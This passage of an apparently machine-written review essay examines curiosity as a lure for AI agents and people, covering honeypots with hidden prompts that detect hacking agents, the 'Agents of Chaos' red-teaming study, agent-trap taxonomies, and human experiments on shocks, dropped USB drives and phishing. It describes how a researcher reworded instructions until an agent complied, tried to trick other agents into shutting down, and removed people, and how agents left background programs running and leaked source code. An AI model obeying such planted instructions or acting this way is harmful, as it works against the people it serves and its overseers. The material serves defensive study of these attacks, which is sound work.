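Cloudflare's account gives no figures for how much time crawlers lost or how many real pages the maze protected. Cloudflare could measure the protection by switching the feature on for a random half of the websites that want it and comparing how many real pages suspected crawlers copy from each half. A crawler's operator could respond by limiting how many pages it takes from each site. The limit would have to be high enough to cover large legitimate sites, so a small site with a maze could still waste a lot of the crawler's time.

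A language-model agent can judge whether a page is relevant, which should help it leave such a maze, but an attacker can make the false trail look relevant too. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026) describes a test in which invented documents cite one another in a circle or lead to dead ends. The agent has to seek information because its task includes tracing a claim to its origin, and following the citations can lead it back to where it began.

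### What Palisade's bait servers caught

Palisade Research, a group that studies AI agents as hackers, put bait servers with weak passwords on the internet to see whether language-model agents were attacking real systems. The researchers listed the servers on search engines that hackers use. Ordinary attack programs follow a script and can't answer questions, so the researchers hid simple questions and commands in the servers' replies. One reply said the password was the name of the first US president. They also timed the responses, because agents in their own tests often answered within about 1.5 seconds, while people took longer.

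In the three months to early 2025, the servers recorded 7,584,034 attempts to interact with them. Eight of these, or about one in a million, came from potential agents. Seven responded to the hidden text but not quickly enough to rule out a person. The eighth passed both tests, with an average response time of 1.6 seconds.

This does not mean that one attacker in a million was an agent, because a single scripted program can make thousands of attempts. The method also misses any agent that ignores hidden commands. The result is nearly two years old, and agent use has grown a great deal since.

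Information-seeking was at most a necessary step in these attacks, since an intruder has to look around a server to break into it. Palisade did not test whether the agents would explore anything useless to the attack.

### Two weeks of trying to break live agents

In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, let twenty researchers interact freely with a group of OpenClaw agents for two weeks. The agents ran continuously and had email accounts, persistent memory, control of their own computers and a shared chat server. Each used either Kimi K2.5 or Claude Opus 4.6.

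One researcher tried to trap an agent called Ash with endless new information. She asked it to keep checking its files until nothing had changed, and it sensibly stopped after about three minutes. She then asked it to write the time of its last check into a file and monitor that file for changes, so that every check would create something new to find, as the remote control did for the noisy TV. Ash wrote two small programs to do the monitoring, said it had finished, and left both running with no instruction to stop. The attack wasted the computer's resources because Ash handled the request carelessly, and information-seeking was incidental.

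The exchange between Ash and another agent, Flux, also began with an instruction. The researcher told them to reply to each other's messages with a comment and a further question, and they continued for about an hour before stopping by themselves. During that time, they also designed a system for coordinating their work without being asked.

In a stranger episode, Ash contacted Flux to compare notes on their projects. Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself, and publicly posted its source code to compare with the supposed copy's. It realized its mistake after about six minutes. Of the episodes in the study, this one looks most like curiosity, because Flux investigated a puzzle that its task did not require it to solve and gave away information in the process. But Flux may have thought that comparing code was part of comparing notes, and one episode is not enough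 to tell which explanation is right.

Another researcher steered Ash through a document he could edit. He persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and save the link in its memory, then added "holidays" on which Ash had to behave in particular ways. When he told Ash to read the document and act on it, Ash refused about half the time. He then reworded the instructions, sometimes using what he had learned from the refusals, until Ash complied. Ash tried to trick other agents into shutting down and removed people from the server. The attack required Ash to seek information by reading the document, but Ash did so on request.

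The agents resisted other attacks. In one case, a researcher emailed two of them, Doug and Mira, pretending to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's chat account. Both dismissed the message as a trick. But they confirmed this by asking the chat account, and an impostor in control of that account would also have reassured them. Shapira and colleagues call this circular verification. It is the same mistake as checking a planted claim against more of the attacker's pages, although the agents happened to reach the right answer here.

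### Lists of traps are not counts

*AI Agent Traps* (Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, Google DeepMind, March 2026) classifies these attacks by what they target: the agent's perception, its reasoning, its memory and learning, its actions, groups of agents, or the person supervising. None of the six classes is specifically about an agent's information-seeking. Pages that falsely seem to agree would probably count as attacks on reasoning.

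The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps that can easily hijack autonomous AI* quotes Franklin as saying that every type of trap has "documented proof-of-concept attacks". The paper itself, however, calls the traps for groups and supervisors more theoretical. A proof of concept shows that an attack is possible, not that it is common, and many of the figures that Franklin and colleagues collect come from proofs of concept. In one test on 280 web pages, for example, hidden text altered a model's summary in 15–29% of cases, which measures how often the trap works on a model that encounters it, not how often models encounter such traps.

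MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques, which security teams use as a common reference, has an entry called *AI Agent Clickbait*. It covers web content that lures an agent into clicking a button, copying code or visiting a page. These attacks need not exploit curiosity, since the definition would also cover a button that an agent presses because it looks like the next step of its task. The name still suggests curiosity because clickbait for people works by withholding an answer. The entry gives no figures for how often such attacks happen.

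### Why incident reports cannot give rates

Incident reports can't be used to calculate how often agents fall for planted pages, because each report records only one success that somebody noticed and chose to publish. The calculation would require knowing how many pages agents open, how many of those are planted, and how many attacks succeed.

Suppose one company's agents open a million pages. Attackers trick them 30 times, and the company notices three of these cases and publishes one. A smaller company's agents open 10,000 pages, and attackers trick them once, which the company notices and publishes. An incident database would list one incident for each company, although the smaller company's agents were tricked more than three times as often per page.

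Controlled studies do not supply the missing numbers either. Chen and colleagues know how many attacks each model faced only because they ensured the planted pages would appear. Shapira and colleagues say they were not trying to estimate failure rates and did not record every unsuccessful attempt. Twenty people trying to break a system will also find far more failures than twenty ordinary users.

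A company that runs agents could do better by randomly sampling their sessions and checking every page they opened, including those that caused no trouble. To estimate how often curiosity led agents to open planted pages, it would also have to record whether each agent already had everything it needed for its task when it opened one.

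## People and animals that pay for information

Psychologists can isolate curiosity more easily than a company that runs agents can, because they can offer people or animals information they can't use. A person or animal that gives something up to get it must want something other than a better decision, though the motive could be boredom or politeness instead of curiosity.

### Paying to know sooner

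The simplest test uses a reward that the subject can't change. *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger* (Lau, Ozono and colleagues, 2020) cites several studies in which animals and people made small sacrifices to learn about such a reward early. Suppose a monkey can press either of two levers, and each gives juice half the time after a ten-second wait. One lever also lights up at once in a colour that shows whether juice is coming. If the monkey still prefers this lever when it gives 10% less juice, it is willing to give up at least that much juice to find out early.

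The monkey might just enjoy seeing the colour that means juice, though, rather than being curious. *Curiosity or savouring* describes experiments that compared these motives in people, using lotteries whose results the participants could not act on. Both motives seem to matter. People wanted to know the result more when it was more uncertain, as curiosity predicts, but they also wanted to know about gains more than losses, as enjoyment of good news predicts.

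People may also pay for information to relieve the unpleasant feeling of uncertainty. In the lottery experiments in *Uncertainty increases curiosity, but decreases happiness*, greater uncertainty made people more curious but less happy. Someone could exploit this by creating uncertainty and then charging for the answer.

### Pens that might give a shock

*The Pandora Effect* (Hsee and Ruan, 2016) tested whether people would accept pain to resolve uncertainty. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Curiosity Leads Us to Seek Out Unpleasant, Even Painful, Outcomes*, the researchers told 54 students they could click some pens, supposedly left over from an earlier experiment, while they waited. Some students saw five pens with red stickers, which would give a shock, and five with green stickers, which would not. The others saw ten pens with yellow stickers and knew only that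 some had batteries.

Students with yellow pens clicked about five, while the others clicked about three, usually two red and one green. Scientific American's *Why People Try Repulsive Things* gives the shares of pens clicked as 51% and 30%.

The difference in pain was probably much smaller than the difference in clicks. Scientific American's *Curiosity Is Not Intrinsically Good* reports that half the pens delivered shocks. If that was true of the yellow ones, five clicks would have given about 2.5 shocks, compared with two for students who knew which pens were live. By this rough count, uncertainty increased clicks by two-thirds but shocks by only a quarter.

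If all the pens looked the same, students who wanted to try both kinds would also have needed more clicks. Hsee and Ruan therefore ran a second study in which every student saw ten pens of each colour. Students could now try both kinds by clicking one red pen and one green pen, but they clicked 42% of the yellow pens and only 14% of the red and green ones. Boredom can explain why they clicked pens, but not why they preferred the yellow ones.

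In a third study, students could click 48 buttons on a screen. Some buttons played the sound of running water, some played nails on a chalkboard, and those marked with a question mark could play either. Students who saw mostly question marks clicked about 39 buttons, while those who saw mostly labelled buttons clicked about 28. The more buttons students clicked, the worse they felt afterwards.

A fourth study, which used hidden pictures of insects, suggests a defence. People who first had to predict how they would feel about their choice uncovered fewer pictures and ended up happier.

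Not every experiment with shocks shows a preference for uncertainty. In *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*, people who were supposed to be entertaining themselves with their thoughts could give themselves no shock, a mild one, a strong one or one of random strength. They showed no clear preference for the random shock, and a large majority tried all four options. Many said they were curious, and fewer people shocked themselves in a version where they had already felt each strength. They may have been curious about how the shocks felt, which they could learn by trying each one once, rather than about which shock would come next.

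The shocks in the pen studies were also mild. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Curiosity Gets the Better of Us* (2016) puts them at about 60 volts, and students could reasonably assume that a university would not leave dangerous pens within their reach. The results show that people accept minor pain to satisfy their curiosity, but not that they would accept serious injury.

### A shock for the secret of a magic trick

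Lau and colleagues measured how willingness to risk a shock changed with curiosity. In their first experiment, 32 people watched short films of magic tricks and rated how much they wanted to know the secret. After each film, they saw a wheel of fortune and could gamble or decline. They might learn the secret after the experiment if they won, but could expect an electric shock if they lost. The researchers had already demonstrated the shock on them. The chance of losing ranged from about 17% to 83%. In other rounds, the prize was food, and the participants had come hungry.

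People gambled less often when a shock was more likely, so they did want to avoid it. At a given level of risk, they gambled more often when they were more curious. Each unit of curiosity in the researchers' model multiplied the odds of gambling by 3.2, enough to raise a 50% chance to 76%. Appetite had almost the same effect, multiplying the odds by 3.1 per unit.

Curious people who gambled seem to have understood the risk and accepted it. Lau and colleagues asked another 29 people to estimate their chances before deciding whether to gamble. Curiosity again predicted who would gamble, but there was no sign that it changed the estimates. A statistical comparison favoured, by about 175 to 1, the explanation that curiosity did not affect them. If people already understand the risk, a more accurate warning might do little to protect them, whereas making people think about how they would feel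 did help in the insect study.

Lau and colleagues found evidence that people accept more risk as their curiosity grows. They measured curiosity but did not manipulate it, so something else about the more intriguing magic tricks could have encouraged people to gamble. Hsee and Ruan's pen studies are stronger evidence of cause and effect, because the researchers changed what people knew about otherwise similar pens.

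### A noisy TV for people

In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) built a version of the noisy TV for people. The 57 participants whose results they analysed moved through a network of pictures by clicking one of three buttons under each. They had to find a goal five times, and knew there were three, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs. Six pictures lay on the route to the goals and two were traps. The other 50 worked like a TV with a remote control. One button on the route led to a random picture among these 50. From there, two buttons led to another random one and the third led back to the route.

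Modirshanechi and colleagues arranged the network so that everybody would reach the same goal every time, but the goal was worth 2 francs to some people and 3 or 4 to others. Those who found the 2-franc goal searched longest and spent the most time among the random pictures, and their searches did not get shorter over the remaining four rounds. Some people who found the 4-franc goal also kept going back to the random pictures, although there was nothing better to find. At the end, 30 of the 57 people could draw the whole route to the goal from memory, which means many of them were not simply lost.

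The researchers compared four computer models of this behaviour. For most people, the best fit was a model that rewarded seeing rare pictures. It fitted better than models that rewarded information gain or surprise, and one with no intrinsic reward. An agent seeking information gain would have lost interest in the random pictures. But the researchers warn that their model, which has about 30 adjustable parameters, may summarise what people did without describing how they think.

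The people with the 2-franc goal had some reason to keep looking, since they knew better goals existed and thought these might be beyond the random pictures. The 4-franc group is a cleaner test of distraction. Modirshanechi and colleagues excluded four people who took more than three times their group's average number of steps, judging that they weren't paying attention. Three of the four were in the 4-franc group, so the exclusion may have removed some of the people most distracted by the pictures.

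Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, reached a different conclusion about what people seek. Their 382 participants guessed which of two foods a cartoon monster liked. The monsters came from four families. Three families' tastes followed rules of increasing difficulty, and the fourth's were random. After practising with each family, participants made 250 guesses about whichever families they chose. Ten and colleagues asked about half the participants to learn as much as possible about all four families and told them there would be a test. They gave the others no goal.

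| Monster family | Share of guesses, no goal | Share of guesses, told to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest rule | 33.0% | 20.6% |
| Middle rule | 21.4% | 19.3% |
| Hardest rule | 22.2% | 23.2% |
| Random | 23.4% | 36.9% |

The people who were trying to learn wasted the most time on noise. The instruction to learn about all four families may have misled them by implying that there was something to learn about each. People without a goal spent slightly less time on the random family than if they had chosen evenly.

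For most people in both groups, the best model of their choices combined their recent success rate with their learning progress, measured as the recent change in that rate. Some people mainly followed progress, and others mainly chose families where they were doing badly. The progress-followers spent less time on the random family, and 64% of them mastered all three rules, compared with 35% of the others. This does not prove that following progress helped them learn, because someone who happens to work out the hardest rule will make progress with that family and look like a progress-follower if they stay with it.

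Progress is also hard to judge from a few guesses. If someone guesses at random 15 times, their success rates in the two halves will differ by about 20 percentage points on average. Learning Progress Monitoring also has noisy rewards, but the noise averages out over many more observations than a person makes in an afternoon.

### Why the two experiments disagree

Noise attracted people in both experiments. Modirshanechi and colleagues attribute this to novelty, but Ten and colleagues find that people follow learning progress, which should lead them away from noise. Modirshanechi and colleagues tested information gain rather than learning progress, though they expect their result to hold for both.

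The two kinds of noise differed in novelty. The random part of the network contained 50 different pictures, many of which a person would seldom have seen. The random monsters came from a family that everyone had already met 15 times, so it offered little novelty. Ten and colleagues also could not test novelty fairly, because a family's familiarity depended only on the person's own earlier choices.

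People also had different aims. *Novelty is not surprise*, an earlier study by Modirshanechi's group, argues that looking in rarely visited places is a natural way to search for a hidden reward, but that someone drawing an accurate map might do better to look where they are most uncertain. Ten and colleagues' task had no hidden reward.

Novelty and learning progress may drive curiosity at different moments. *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues) found that people stayed longer in an environment when they were making more progress there. When they left, both novelty and the progress they expected to make influenced where they went next. An adversary might therefore attract people with something new but need to teach them something to keep them. One could test this by giving Ten and colleagues' random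 family a new appearance at every guess. If people then spent more time on it, novelty would be the likely reason.

### Lost drives and party photographs

In *Users Really Do Plug in USB Drives They Find* (2016), Tischer, Durumeric and colleagues dropped 297 USB drives on a university campus as bait for people who did not know they were in an experiment. People took 290 of the drives and opened files on 135, so between 45% and 98% were plugged into a computer. An attacker could have used some of them to take control of the finder's computer.

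| Appearance of the drive | Drives on which someone opened a file |
|---|---|
| Keys attached | 53% |
| Labelled "confidential" | 50% |
| Labelled "final exam solutions" | 50% |
| No label | 45% |
| Owner's name and contact details | 29% |

Curiosity does not seem to have been the main motive, because labels promising secrets made no clear difference. People opened files on drives with these labels no more often than on drives with keys, and only slightly more often than on drives with no label, a difference that could easily be chance. They opened files least often when they could contact the owner without looking inside, although this difference could also be chance. Of 62 finders surveyed, 68% said they wanted to return the drive and 18% said they were curious.

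People may have given the more flattering answer, though, and the files they opened don't entirely fit it. The drives without a tempting label contained holiday photographs and the owner's CV, which was the obvious place to look for an address. Among 33 finders who agreed to share their data, 14 opened the CV first and 13 opened a photograph. Tischer and colleagues suggest that people plugged in the drive to help and then became curious, although some may have opened the photographs hoping to recognise the owner. An attacker can therefore rely on kindness to get a drive plugged in, but may benefit from curiosity if a particular file has to be opened.

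Curiosity was a more common reason in a phishing experiment. In *Unpacking Spear Phishing Susceptibility*, Benenson, Gassmann and Landwirth (2017) sent 1,255 people, most of them students, a link to photographs of a New Year's Eve party. The message came from a fictitious sender and asked them not to share the pictures with anyone who had not been there. Twenty percent of those who received the link by email clicked it, as did 42.5% of those who received it on Facebook.

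Benenson and colleagues later asked people why they had clicked. Of the 117 who admitted clicking, 34% said they were curious and explained that they knew the pictures could not be meant for them. Another 27% said the message fitted their situation, for example because they were expecting party photographs, and 16% thought they might know the sender. About 7% were afraid that a stranger had pictures of them, so they also wanted information, but for a practical reason. Even without the clicks from curious people, most of the clicks would have remained.

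These figures depend on what people remembered and were willing to admit. About 25% of all participants had clicked, but only 16% of those who answered the survey said they had. The share who give curiosity as their reason also varies with the bait. Benenson and colleagues cite an experiment with unexplained QR codes on flyers, in which 64% of the people who scanned one and answered a survey said they were curious. Someone who finds a lost drive may want to return it to its owner, but people have little reason to scan an unexplained code except to find out what it is.

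Experimenters could rely less on such explanations if they measured curiosity separately. *Real or bogus* describes a suitable method. After a lottery game, participants learn how much they have won and can then pay to find out which lottery the computer used, although knowing this can no longer affect anything. But the researchers tested susceptibility to phishing with a quiz in which nobody had to click a link. Sending phishing messages to the same people would show whether those who pay more for useless facts also click more often.

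### From people to artificial agents

In the pen studies, Hsee and Ruan made harmful objects more attractive by hiding information about them, and the information had no use beyond satisfying curiosity. The experiments with language-model agents have no equivalent. The phishing and memory-stick experiments show that bait can lead people to take an action somebody else has chosen, but curiosity was only one of several reasons they took it.

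Studies of people and animals are weak evidence about artificial agents. Human curiosity may depend on brain systems that also respond to food. Lau and colleagues scanned 61 people and found more activity in the striatum, a region involved in reward, when participants accepted gambles for either food or answers. The British Psychological Society notes that such interpretations of brain activity are tentative. But if this one is right, the craving for an answer comes from a system that a language model does not have. For an agent with a curiosity bonus, the reward formula is a better guide to behavior than studies of people.

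The agents that Engländer and colleagues tested usually ignored complete solutions to their tasks, which many people would have found hard to resist. This suggests that language models don't imitate human curiosity, even though they learned from text that people wrote.

The design of the pen studies is more useful for research on artificial agents than their results. An experimenter could give an agent a task and thirty files that can't help with it. Ten files would be labelled as harmless, ten would carry a warning that opening them uses up some of the agent's remaining steps, and ten would have no label. An agent that opened files at random, or because it was told to check everything, would open all three kinds equally often. If it opened the unlabelled files more often than either of the other kinds, uncertainty itself would be attracting it.
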